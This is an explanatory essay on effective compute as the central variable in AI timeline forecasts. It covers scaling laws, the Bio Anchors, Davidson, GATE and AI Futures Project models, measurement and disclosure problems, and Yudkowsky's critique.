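# Objections to effective compute as the master variable of AI forecasts

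## What effective compute is and how forecasts use it

Effective compute is the computing power a developer uses to train an AI system, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the developer's software. Many forecasts of advanced AI rest on this one quantity. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute an AI would need to do, say, all the intellectual work that people do, projects how fast the supply will grow, and finds the year when supply will meet that requirement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, call such forecasts compute-centric models and report that the models' central estimates, as of early 2026, fall in the 2030s. Critics dispute the measure, the projected growth and the requirement.

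### Training compute and scaling laws

A current AI system is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed data through the network in batches and adjust the parameters a little after each one to improve the network's predictions. This process consists of additions and multiplications. One such operation on real numbers is a FLOP, and training compute is the number of FLOP in the whole run. *GATE* (2025), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a benchmark. An H100 costs about 30,000 dollars and performs around $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, or $3 \times 10^{22}$ in a year. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take one H100 more than 300 years, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips.

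The link from compute to results comes from scaling laws. The usual yardstick during training is loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as language models and their training data grow. Epoch AI uses the 2022 law in one of its forecasting models:

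$$L = L_0 + pN^{-\alpha} + qD^{-\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, $p$ and $q$ are fitted constants, and $L_0$ is a floor that no amount of scaling gets below. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about 0.34 and 0.28. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so compute grows with the product of $N$ and $D$. If a developer splits each compute budget optimally between $N$ and $D$, the loss above the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power $-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is about −0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 30% of the remaining loss above the floor.

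Because equal factors of compute bring equal proportional gains, forecasters count compute in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They also use loss to predict capability, meaning test scores or the share of some job that an AI can do. That prediction requires an assumption beyond the scaling law, though test scores do tend to rise with compute.

### Better software as a shift of the curve

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many different tests on one scale, relates capability to the logarithm of training compute $F$ by a straight line:

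$$\text{capability} = k \log_{10} F + b$$

Suppose researchers find a better way to train, so that a model of the same size and cost comes out more capable. The line then moves up or, equivalently, moves left, since the old level of capability now takes less compute. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI shows the line moving left, and gives as examples a new method of encoding the position of each word and the filtering of training data. Software progress means any fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability, so it includes better data. Algorithmic innovation is narrower and covers only changes in architecture, optimiser or training method.

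Moving left by a fixed distance on a logarithmic axis divides compute by a fixed factor. If the innovation raises $b$ by $\Delta b$ and leaves the slope $k$ unchanged, the old method needs $10^{\Delta b/k}$ times as much compute to match the new one. Forecasters use this factor to convert ideas into FLOP. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points and the innovation adds 5 points at every model size, the innovation is worth a factor of $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2, in compute.

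A single factor describes the gain only if the old and new lines are parallel. If the innovation changes the slope $k$, its gain is scale-dependent, meaning that the factor depends on where one measures it. The main estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assume that progress changes only the intercept $b$.

### The compute-equivalent gain, and a worked example

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines compute-equivalent gain in a way that covers both cases. The gain of a new training method over an older reference method is a function $f(C)$ such that the new method performs as well with compute $C/f(C)$ as the reference method does with compute $C$. This function is constant if the lines are parallel and grows or shrinks with $C$ if they fan out.

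Researchers can measure this directly in experiments. Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models), changed one component at a time, such as the activation function or the optimiser, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The ratio of the compute needed by two versions is the gain at that loss.

Nobody can rerun a decade of frontier AI in this way, so for long periods forecasters work backwards from the total improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the convention of writing capability as $A$ times training compute and attributing to $A$ any improvement that the growth in compute doesn't explain. Economists estimate productivity the same way, as the Solow residual, which is the part of economic growth left over after counting labour and capital.

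Effective compute is then

$$\text{effective compute} = A \times \text{training compute}$$

where $A$ is the compute-equivalent gain of the current software over the reference method. Suppose a developer trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the developer's software is nine times as efficient as the reference method, say the standard recipe of 2022. Effective compute is $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The chips still performed only $10^{25}$ operations. The larger figure is what somebody stuck with the 2022 recipe would have to spend for an equally capable model, and it agrees with the definition of the gain, because $9 \times 10^{25}$ divided by 9 is $10^{25}$.

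Suppose the next run uses four times the training compute, and software has improved threefold since the last one. Training compute is now $4 \times 10^{25}$, $A$ is 27, and effective compute is about $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Effective compute has grown 12-fold, a factor of 4 from chips times a factor of 3 from software. The two are interchangeable in a forecast, so a threefold improvement in software advances the predicted date exactly as much as a threefold increase in training compute.

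The figure depends on the reference method. If the standard recipe of 2024 was already three times as efficient as that of 2022, the first run in the example comes to $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of 2024 quality, though the model is the same. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Comparing a requirement in 2020 FLOP with a supply in 2025 FLOP, without converting, would then introduce a tenfold error. The scale at which efficiency gains are measured also matters. If the ninefold gain had been only threefold in small experiments, a forecaster who relied on those experiments would have put the first run's effective compute at a third of its true value.

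### Bio Anchors and the basic calculation

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, wrote the report that gave this style of forecasting its present form. The report, known as Bio Anchors, is about transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, using several biological anchors: the brain itself, a human lifetime, the genome and evolution. Since nobody knows which comparison is right, if any is, the estimate is a probability distribution across many orders of magnitude.

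Cotra compared this with a projection of supply based on how much money a developer would spend on the largest training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how much more each FLOP would achieve as software improved. The forecaster sets the trends for all three in advance, and the software factor depends only on time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which reviews earlier models, gives Cotra's median as 2050.

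A close relative of Bio Anchors from Epoch AI shows the arithmetic in full. Let $I_t$ be the dollars spent on the largest run in year $t$, $F_t$ the FLOP per dollar, and $A_t$ the software factor. Transformative AI is achievable in the first year in which

$$A_t \times I_t \times F_t > T$$

where $T$ is the requirement. For 2023, Epoch put spending at 61 million dollars and hardware at about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, which multiplies out to $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. From there spending grows until it hits a cap, a small share of world output. Hardware improves along its historical trend. Software improves at the rate that researchers had measured in computer vision, with an adjustment for the difference between that field and this one, and levels off at a ceiling. A computer then runs the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain number afresh, and the share of runs that have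 passed the threshold by a given year is the probability for that year.

Epoch derives $T$ from a scaling law rather than from the brain. It extrapolates the law to the point where an expert reader would need a text about as long as a scientific paper, or longer, to tell a language model's writing from a human expert's. Because automating research may take less compute than imitating researchers word by word, Epoch treats the result as an upper bound and shifts the distribution down. The default settings gave a median year of 2029, about two decades before Cotra's. Both forecasts compare supply with a threshold in the same way, so the inequality does little to determine the dates, which come from $T$ and the growth rates.

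### Letting AI speed up its own research

Bio Anchors assumes that AI has no significant effects until the year it becomes transformative. Davidson's takeoff model drops that assumption but keeps the framework, as Davidson says in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the draft report. The model estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

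This takes two requirements. The one for full automation comes from the same sort of reasoning as Cotra's. The one for 20% sits below it by a ratio called the effective FLOP gap, which Davidson's best guess puts at 10,000. Davidson interpolates between the two, so that every increase in effective compute puts some further tasks within reach of AI. Among these are tasks in hardware and software research, and this closes a loop:

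1. The effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of research tasks AI can do.
2. That share, together with the computing power available for running the AI and for experiments, determines how much research gets done.
3. More research raises software efficiency, though each further gain takes more effort than the last.
4. Software efficiency times training compute gives the new effective compute, and the loop starts again.

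In Davidson's framework, research effort increases the software factor, and that effort is mostly human at first and mostly AI later. On Davidson's numbers, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about three years, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts Davidson's original forecast for full automation at 2040. Davidson explicitly counts every kind of algorithmic progress as more effective compute per FLOP, and assumes that advanced AI will come from improving and scaling the current approach to machine learning, with no new paradigm.

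*GATE*, from Epoch AI, builds the same idea into a model of the whole economy. An imaginary planner decides each year how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest, including in chips and in hardware and software research. The investment produces effective compute, which automates tasks. Automation raises output, which pays for more investment.

The user can set the requirement, again $T$, and its default follows the tradition of Moravec (who compared computers with brains decades ago) and Cotra. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at its initial level until effective compute comes within the FLOP gap of $T$. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute and reaches 100% at $T$. Suppose AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, $T$ is $10^{34}$ FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude. The share stays at 10% until effective compute reaches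 $10^{30}$ FLOP, then rises to 55% at $10^{32}$, halfway to $T$ on the logarithmic scale. The gap's size matters a lot, since with a gap of two orders of magnitude the share would still be 10% at $10^{32}$ FLOP.

GATE also counts the compute a model uses when it runs, since a model can often solve a harder problem if it has longer to work on it. With the settings in the paper's example, running a model for 100 times as long has the same effect as training it with 10 times as much compute, so a $10^{30}$ FLOP model given that extra time performs like a $10^{31}$ FLOP one.

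Money feeds the software factor. If $S$ is software efficiency and $I$ is spending on software research, then the growth rate of $S$ is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda}$$

The constant $\theta$ sets how productive research is to begin with, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly growth responds to spending. A positive $\phi$ means that good ideas get harder to find. With $\phi = 1$, for instance, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth that the same budget buys. Another term slows progress to zero as $S$ nears a maximum. Unlike Davidson, Epoch doesn't track human or AI researchers separately, which keeps the model simple but hides what the money pays for. Software gets extra weight because a better algorithm applies to every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only with chips not yet bought. At its median settings, the model reaches full automation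 in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

### Replacing the brain with a benchmark

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released its own model in December 2025. The model keeps the feedback loop but no longer bases the requirement on the human brain. The group argued in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that test results now give better evidence about the requirement than biology does. It uses a test from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The test measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

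The first target is an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. To estimate how much effective compute this requires, the forecasters plot the historical rise in time horizons against effective compute instead of calendar time. They extend the curve to the horizon they judge an Automated Coder would need and take the effective compute at that point as the requirement.

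This depends on judging how long a horizon is enough and what shape the curve has. The group prefers a curve on which each doubling comes more easily than the last, arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that switching to a plain exponential, with everything else held fixed, delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With an exponential that followed the faster pace of recent models, the date was 2030.

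The software factor has more behind it than in any of the earlier models. Research effort is the product of two things. One is research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The other is the rate at which a company gets experiments done, which depends on coding labour, human and AI, and on experiment compute, the computing power that goes to research trials and not to the final training run. Labour and experiment compute complement each other, so a company that adds AI coders without adding chips gains less and less. Software efficiency then follows

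$$\dot S = S^{1-\phi} \times \text{research effort}$$

Dividing both sides by $S$ gives GATE's equation, with research effort in place of dollars. Effective compute is $S$ times training compute. As it rises, AI takes over more of the coding and acquires better taste, which raises research effort. In most of the simulations, software contributes more to progress than training compute does.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplified the model and found its conclusions fairly robust. No change in the equations could remove the uncertainty about how to measure software progress, or about how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate.

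The group has revised its forecasts several times since. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed how the model sets its requirement. They conceded that it was unclear what time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up that company's software engineers. They gave uplift the most weight.

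In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, took 20 as the level of an Automated Coder, and guessed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This version does not use effective compute. The full model uses the current uplift and its doubling time to determine the curve that links effective compute to automated coding. The effective compute required is the point where that curve meets the definition of an Automated Coder. After each author weighted the three methods and adjusted for what the model leaves out, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

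The forecasts changed again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

In August, the project's website stopped displaying effective compute by default and switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Inside the model, the two are the same quantity in different units, since each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to the index. But the forecasters explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that defining effective compute requires some measure of capability to give "equally capable" a meaning. They added that the idea of training compute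 as one number that determines capability seemed "increasingly fraught".

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls a single multiplier for software progress misspecified, because software gains have depended on the scale of training. *GATE* lists the same simplification among its own limits, along with its neglect of data. Some critics hold that the arrival of advanced AI depends on knowledge, and others point to researchers, experiments and organisations. Critics also question whether conceptual breakthroughs belong on a smooth trend, and whether a residual can explain capability or only restate it. Critics of the biological anchors object that brains and training runs aren't comparable, and that a compute requirement spread over so many orders of magnitude leaves the date highly uncertain.

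## The case for compute as the main variable

Forecasters who build on compute rely on four claims: outsiders can count compute in physical units, it has grown steadily, more of it causes more capability, and it limits both the search for better software and the size of the final training run. The first two claims have the firmest evidence, but that evidence concerns training compute. Forecasts use effective compute, which also depends on a software factor $A$ that nobody can measure by inspecting the hardware.

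### Counting FLOP

Apart from differences in numerical precision, a FLOP is the same operation in any year and at any company. An outsider can estimate a training run's total from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, or from the size of the model and the amount of training text. An analyst can compare the two estimates and look for an error if they disagree badly, which nobody can do with estimates of research talent.

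Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives 4.4x a year for notable AI models of every kind since 2010. The growth comes from more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Training costs have risen 3.5x a year, and since 2023 chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2x a year, close to the measured 5x, although the periods don't match exactly.

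Sarma and colleagues think the methods of AI forecasting are immature, but they still find "genuine predictive signal" in compute trends because the trends follow from the economics of hardware. The same economics suggests that the compute used in frontier runs can't keep growing 5x a year. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If frontier runs keep growing 5x a year, the share of new chips they need will double every year. A run that took 2% of new capacity would need 32% four years later. The leading companies can outgrow the market for now, since most of the world's AI compute belongs to others. Epoch AI expects they may hold a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend on total chip production, in an industry whose capital spending is already close to a trillion dollars a year.

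### What happens when only compute changes

In scaling experiments, researchers hold the training method fixed and find that the loss falls as they increase compute, so a change of method can't explain the improvement. This is better evidence for the importance of compute than a historical correlation between compute and capability, which would prove little because money, staff and data grew over the same years.

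*GATE* adds two arguments from history. One is the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued in 2019 that over 70 years, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The other is a prediction by Moravec, who estimated in 1976 that the brain's visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems of the day. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would close that gap in about 40 years, and computer vision had become impressive by 2016. But this is a single success picked out afterwards, and it can't separate the effect of compute from that of the large labelled image sets and network designs that arrived in the same period.

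Loss also differs from what forecasters want to predict. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) made the same kind of comparison for time horizons, using two families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes that the developer trained in nearly the same way. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's by running METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

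On logarithmic axes, the results lie close to parallel straight lines over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Once each combination of model family and benchmark has its own starting level, one shared slope explains 91% of the remaining variation. Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest model had relatively little data for its size. Correcting for this raises the figure to 95%. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times the compute with the same method gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

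This is fairly direct evidence that compute causes capability, but it comes from two model families, and the lines flatten a little at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. The correction for Llama also illustrates that extra compute does less when the amount of training text is fixed.

Training compute doesn't account for all recent progress either. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI fits a single trend of 5x a year to training compute for the whole period since 2020, so a faster rise in training compute isn't the obvious explanation. A defender of effective compute can point to the extra compute that reasoning models use when they run, or can attribute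 the difference to the software factor, $A$. The second reply keeps effective compute as a predictor by including in $A$ whatever training compute doesn't explain.

### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues also wrote down what follows if compute limits software research too. Their model starts from

$$Y = F(AC)$$

where $Y$ is METR's time horizon at 50% success, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the software factor. $F$ can be any smooth function. This is the effective-compute assumption in its barest form: two developers with the same product $AC$ get the same time horizon, however they came by it. Software improves according to

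$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is experiment compute, a positive $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly progress responds to experiments. GATE and the AI Futures Project's model use equations of the same shape. The difference is that experiment compute is now the only input to research, and researchers don't appear at all.

The forecast follows in four steps:

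1. The growth rate of $Y$ is the growth rate of $C$ plus the growth rate of $A$, multiplied by an elasticity $\varepsilon$. The elasticity is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
2. Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. For that rate to settle down, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of $E$. With compute growing as fast as it has been, this adjustment has a half-life of months.
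3. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a company's research compute, $C$ and $E$ both grow at the rate of the total. The growth rate of the time horizon is then $\varepsilon(1+\lambda/\beta)$ times the growth rate of compute.
4. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months and compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. Since both rates were constant, $\varepsilon$ must have been constant too, which makes $F$ a power law.

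If the power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons, so their doubling time goes from seven months to fourteen.

The model assumes that compute limits software research, so it can't be evidence for that claim. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable and say it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve software at an accelerating pace without more chips. They also tested a version in which human researchers contribute. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so human hiring makes little difference. AI labour might matter more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling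 about every month. The model's equations don't settle the dispute over whether those agents can make up for scarce experiment compute, because that depends on how research itself works.

Whitfill and colleagues built a scenario from OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that hardware would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. In this scenario, compute grows at about its old pace until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years.

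More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slowdown. If growth halves, for example, a milestone that was due three years after the slowdown began would take six. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the curve to flatten as the Llama and Qwen results suggest it might, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

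The scenario is meant mainly as an illustration. As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. At the recent rate of chip improvement, that means their computing power is growing roughly 6x and 4.5x a year, though some of the money pays for serving customers. Neither company shows signs of a slowdown yet, but the scenario doesn't include one before 2028.

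### The simplifications GATE accepts

Epoch AI listed the weaknesses of effective compute when it built *GATE* on the concept. One is that each update to the parameters starts from the result of the previous one, so part of training has to happen in sequence and extra chips can't speed it up. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs somewhere beyond $10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ FLOP. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If training compute grows 5x a year, runs would reach the bottom of that range in about two years and the top in about six, so a limit of this kind could matter within the period the forecasts cover.

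A single number also doesn't distinguish progress that reduces the compute needed for an existing ability from progress that makes a new one possible. Both raise $A$. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, can reproduce most of what a leading model does with a fraction of the compute, but it does much less to extend what the best models can do. A new architecture might do the reverse, opening up tasks no earlier system could manage while saving little compute on the old ones. *GATE* also leaves out scale-dependent gains and the supply of data. A shortage of data would make its forecasts too early, while the other omissions could move the dates either way.

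Epoch AI keeps effective compute for three reasons. The relation between efficiency gains and new capabilities is too poorly understood for the two to be modelled separately. Few other factors predict large-scale AI progress as well as compute adjusted for software. And the leading laboratories have found the concept useful in their own planning. Poor understanding of the alternatives is a good reason to keep using a simple measure, but it doesn't show how large the resulting error is. The claim that laboratories find the concept useful is easier to check.

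### How Anthropic used the measure

Epoch AI's example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of dangerous capabilities whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. One trigger was an increase of 4x or more in effective compute. Anthropic defined a $K$-fold increase as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from training the baseline model with $K$ times as much compute. It planned to track this during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, using a weighted set of data from fields such as coding and science.

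So Anthropic was measuring performance and expressing the result in units of compute. In its policy, Anthropic called the best way to do this "an open research question", even though it has full access to its own training records. It had no such metric for post-training, the further training and tuning that follow pretraining. A separate trigger required a new assessment after six months' worth of post-training improvements. Anthropic used elapsed time because it couldn't yet estimate the effect of these improvements more precisely.

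The trigger is no longer in the policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, instead requires a risk report every three to six months, with an additional analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic's stated motive for the new approach was that one company can't control the total risk while its competitors press ahead, so the change is only weak evidence against effective compute.

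The idea still appears in a footnote explaining what doubling the speed of AI progress would mean. If a normal year brings 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms, the "effective scaleup" is 9x. At double speed, one year would bring two normal years' progress, or 81x. The threshold itself refers to the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities", and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to make operational.

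### What outsiders can no longer measure

The measurability argument was stronger when developers published more. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate of training compute. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. METR time horizons existed for 26 systems, all closed, and only seven of those also had a compute estimate.

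A forecaster who wants to plot time horizons against the training compute of individual models therefore has seven data points, and most recent frontier models are missing. Disclosure depends on the company, the date and whether the model is open, so a line through the seven points may partly reflect which companies disclose. Costa fits such a line but declines to interpret it causally. Whitfill and colleagues avoided the problem by using company-wide compute for the long trend and open-weight models for the slope, so they had to infer some time horizons from other tests.

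The sample is only a selection, and developers' private records may be much fuller. But Epoch AI's figures support the same conclusion. Its counts of large models include only those that were publicly announced and whose training compute it can estimate. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and as of mid-2026 its training run was still the largest on record. If the largest runs had kept growing 5x a year, one would have reached about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by then. Either growth had slowed, or there were larger runs whose compute outsiders couldn't estimate.

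Even a published total may cover only pretraining. Developers now spend substantial compute on post-training, much of it reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they mostly don't publish the amounts. They also rarely disclose how much compute a model used during a test. If post-training grows from a small share of the total to a large one, a series based on pretraining will show a slowdown that hasn't happened, and the effect of the uncounted compute will be wrongly attributed to the software factor.

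The outcome variable, time horizon, also has problems. Among the seven systems with time horizons on both the original and revised versions of METR's test, a doubling on the original corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the revised version. The proportionality result needs a constant growth rate, and whether growth appears constant depends somewhat on which version the forecaster uses.

Most of the other inputs are harder to measure than compute. Researcher headcounts are available for some companies, but they count a novice and a star equally and leave out AI agents. Training text is counted in tokens, and open-weight developers may report the total, but no accepted unit captures the text's quality. New ideas have no unit, and forecasters usually record them as the compute they save. Costa reviewed 16 other directions for measurement, from algorithmic efficiency to field experiments with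 workers, and found none that could replace compute as a single number.

Spending can be easier for outsiders to measure than compute. Epoch AI can report that Anthropic spent 433 million dollars on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly 10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though nobody outside the company can give a reliable FLOP count for its latest models. But the total combines training, experiments and serving customers, and each dollar buys more computation than it did a year earlier. To use the total in an equation like $Y = F(AC)$, a forecaster has to split it by use and convert it to FLOP. Whitfill and colleagues did this for OpenAI and acknowledge that they had to guess which chips the company used, what it paid and how fully it used them.

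Compute is still the best-measured physical input for the industry as a whole, because analysts can count chips sold. It is also a reasonable measure for a company whose spending is public. For individual closed models, the argument that compute is easy to measure now depends on disclosure. Developers could solve much of this problem by publishing the FLOP used for each model, with pretraining and post-training listed separately.

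## The case that knowledge, not computing power, decides when AI arrives

If every developer published its FLOP, forecasters would know the supply of compute, but they would still have to say how much an advanced AI needs. Some critics think nobody can know that in advance. The best-known of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, attacked Cotra's Bio Anchors report and earlier forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky also wrote Open Philanthropy's lines, but real replies soon followed.

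### Yudkowsky's argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. The compute needed to build a human-level AI depends on how well the builder understands how to make one.
2. That understanding grows, but nobody can plot its growth, or say how much compute each level of understanding calls for.
3. So nobody can state the compute requirement for a future year.
4. A forecast date is the point where the supply of compute meets the requirement. A curve of supply alone therefore gives no date.

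In symbols, let $C(t)$ be the compute available in year $t$, $K(t)$ the state of knowledge, and $R(K)$ the compute required at that state of knowledge. Human-level AI becomes possible in the first year in which

$$C(t) \geq R(K(t))$$

Forecasters have decent data on $C$. Yudkowsky objects that they have no graph of $K$ or $R$, and have been studying $C$ because it is the one they can observe.

Bio Anchors makes some allowance for knowledge. Dividing both sides of the inequality $A_t \times I_t \times F_t > T$ by the software factor $A_t$ leaves physical compute on the left and $T/A_t$ on the right, so $T/A_t$ plays the same role as $R(K(t))$. Cotra assumed that $T/A_t$ halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky doubted that a smooth multiplier could represent a real discovery. On his view, the people who build human-level AI will have found a route that uses compute differently, rather than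 a more efficient version of Cotra's.

The 2007 Netflix competition shows why knowledge matters. Netflix had offered a million dollars for a better way to predict film ratings, and that year's winning entry averaged the outputs of 107 models. Today a team with that much compute would train one larger model. Yudkowsky recalls that at the time, wider networks helped little, deeper ones didn't work, and researchers had no standard way to turn a lot more compute into better results.

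The essay's main historical case is more doubtful. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about $10^{13}$ operations per second and projected that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They did in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky treats this as a failed forecast of AI for 2010. In the essay's comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called that a misreading, since Moravec expected the same power in a 10-million-dollar machine before 2010 and in a 1,000-dollar computer by 2030. Christiano took the forecast to be somewhere between those dates. Still, hardware of that power wasn't enough for human-level AI in 2008. The argument about knowledge requires only that, and doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's separate claim that a brain's computation is no better a guide to AI than its energy use.

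### Upper bounds and earlier dates

A forecaster who accepts all this might still treat the compute estimate as an upper bound on what human-level AI requires, and the year that much compute becomes affordable as a rough latest date for its arrival. Training a brain-sized network with present methods is one possible route to human-level AI, and probably a wasteful one. By the time a developer can afford it, somebody will have taken that route or one that needs less compute. The bound is soft because the route might not work.

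Yudkowsky guessed that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained as in 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. Models have since gone far past GPT-4. But developers have also changed how they train them, most obviously by adding the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, so nobody has run quite the experiment Yudkowsky had in mind.

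Yet Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and admitted to an implied median "well before 2050". Researchers seldom lose a good method once they have it, and they have every incentive to look for methods that need less compute, so the compute required for AI falls over time. Yudkowsky illustrated this with biological anchors, while insisting that the anchors were bad. In 1960, the known way to produce a mind with the least compute might have been to rerun evolution on a computer, which would take around $10^{43}$ operations. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used in current training, reduced that figure by about ten orders of magnitude. Further ideas should bring it closer to the compute that a single brain uses.

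These two positions are in tension. The imaginary Open Philanthropy asked how Yudkowsky could know that the estimate was too high if it wasn't even an upper bound. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this and split his claim in two. The first part was that the method provides very little information about dates, and the second was that Cotra's dates look too late.

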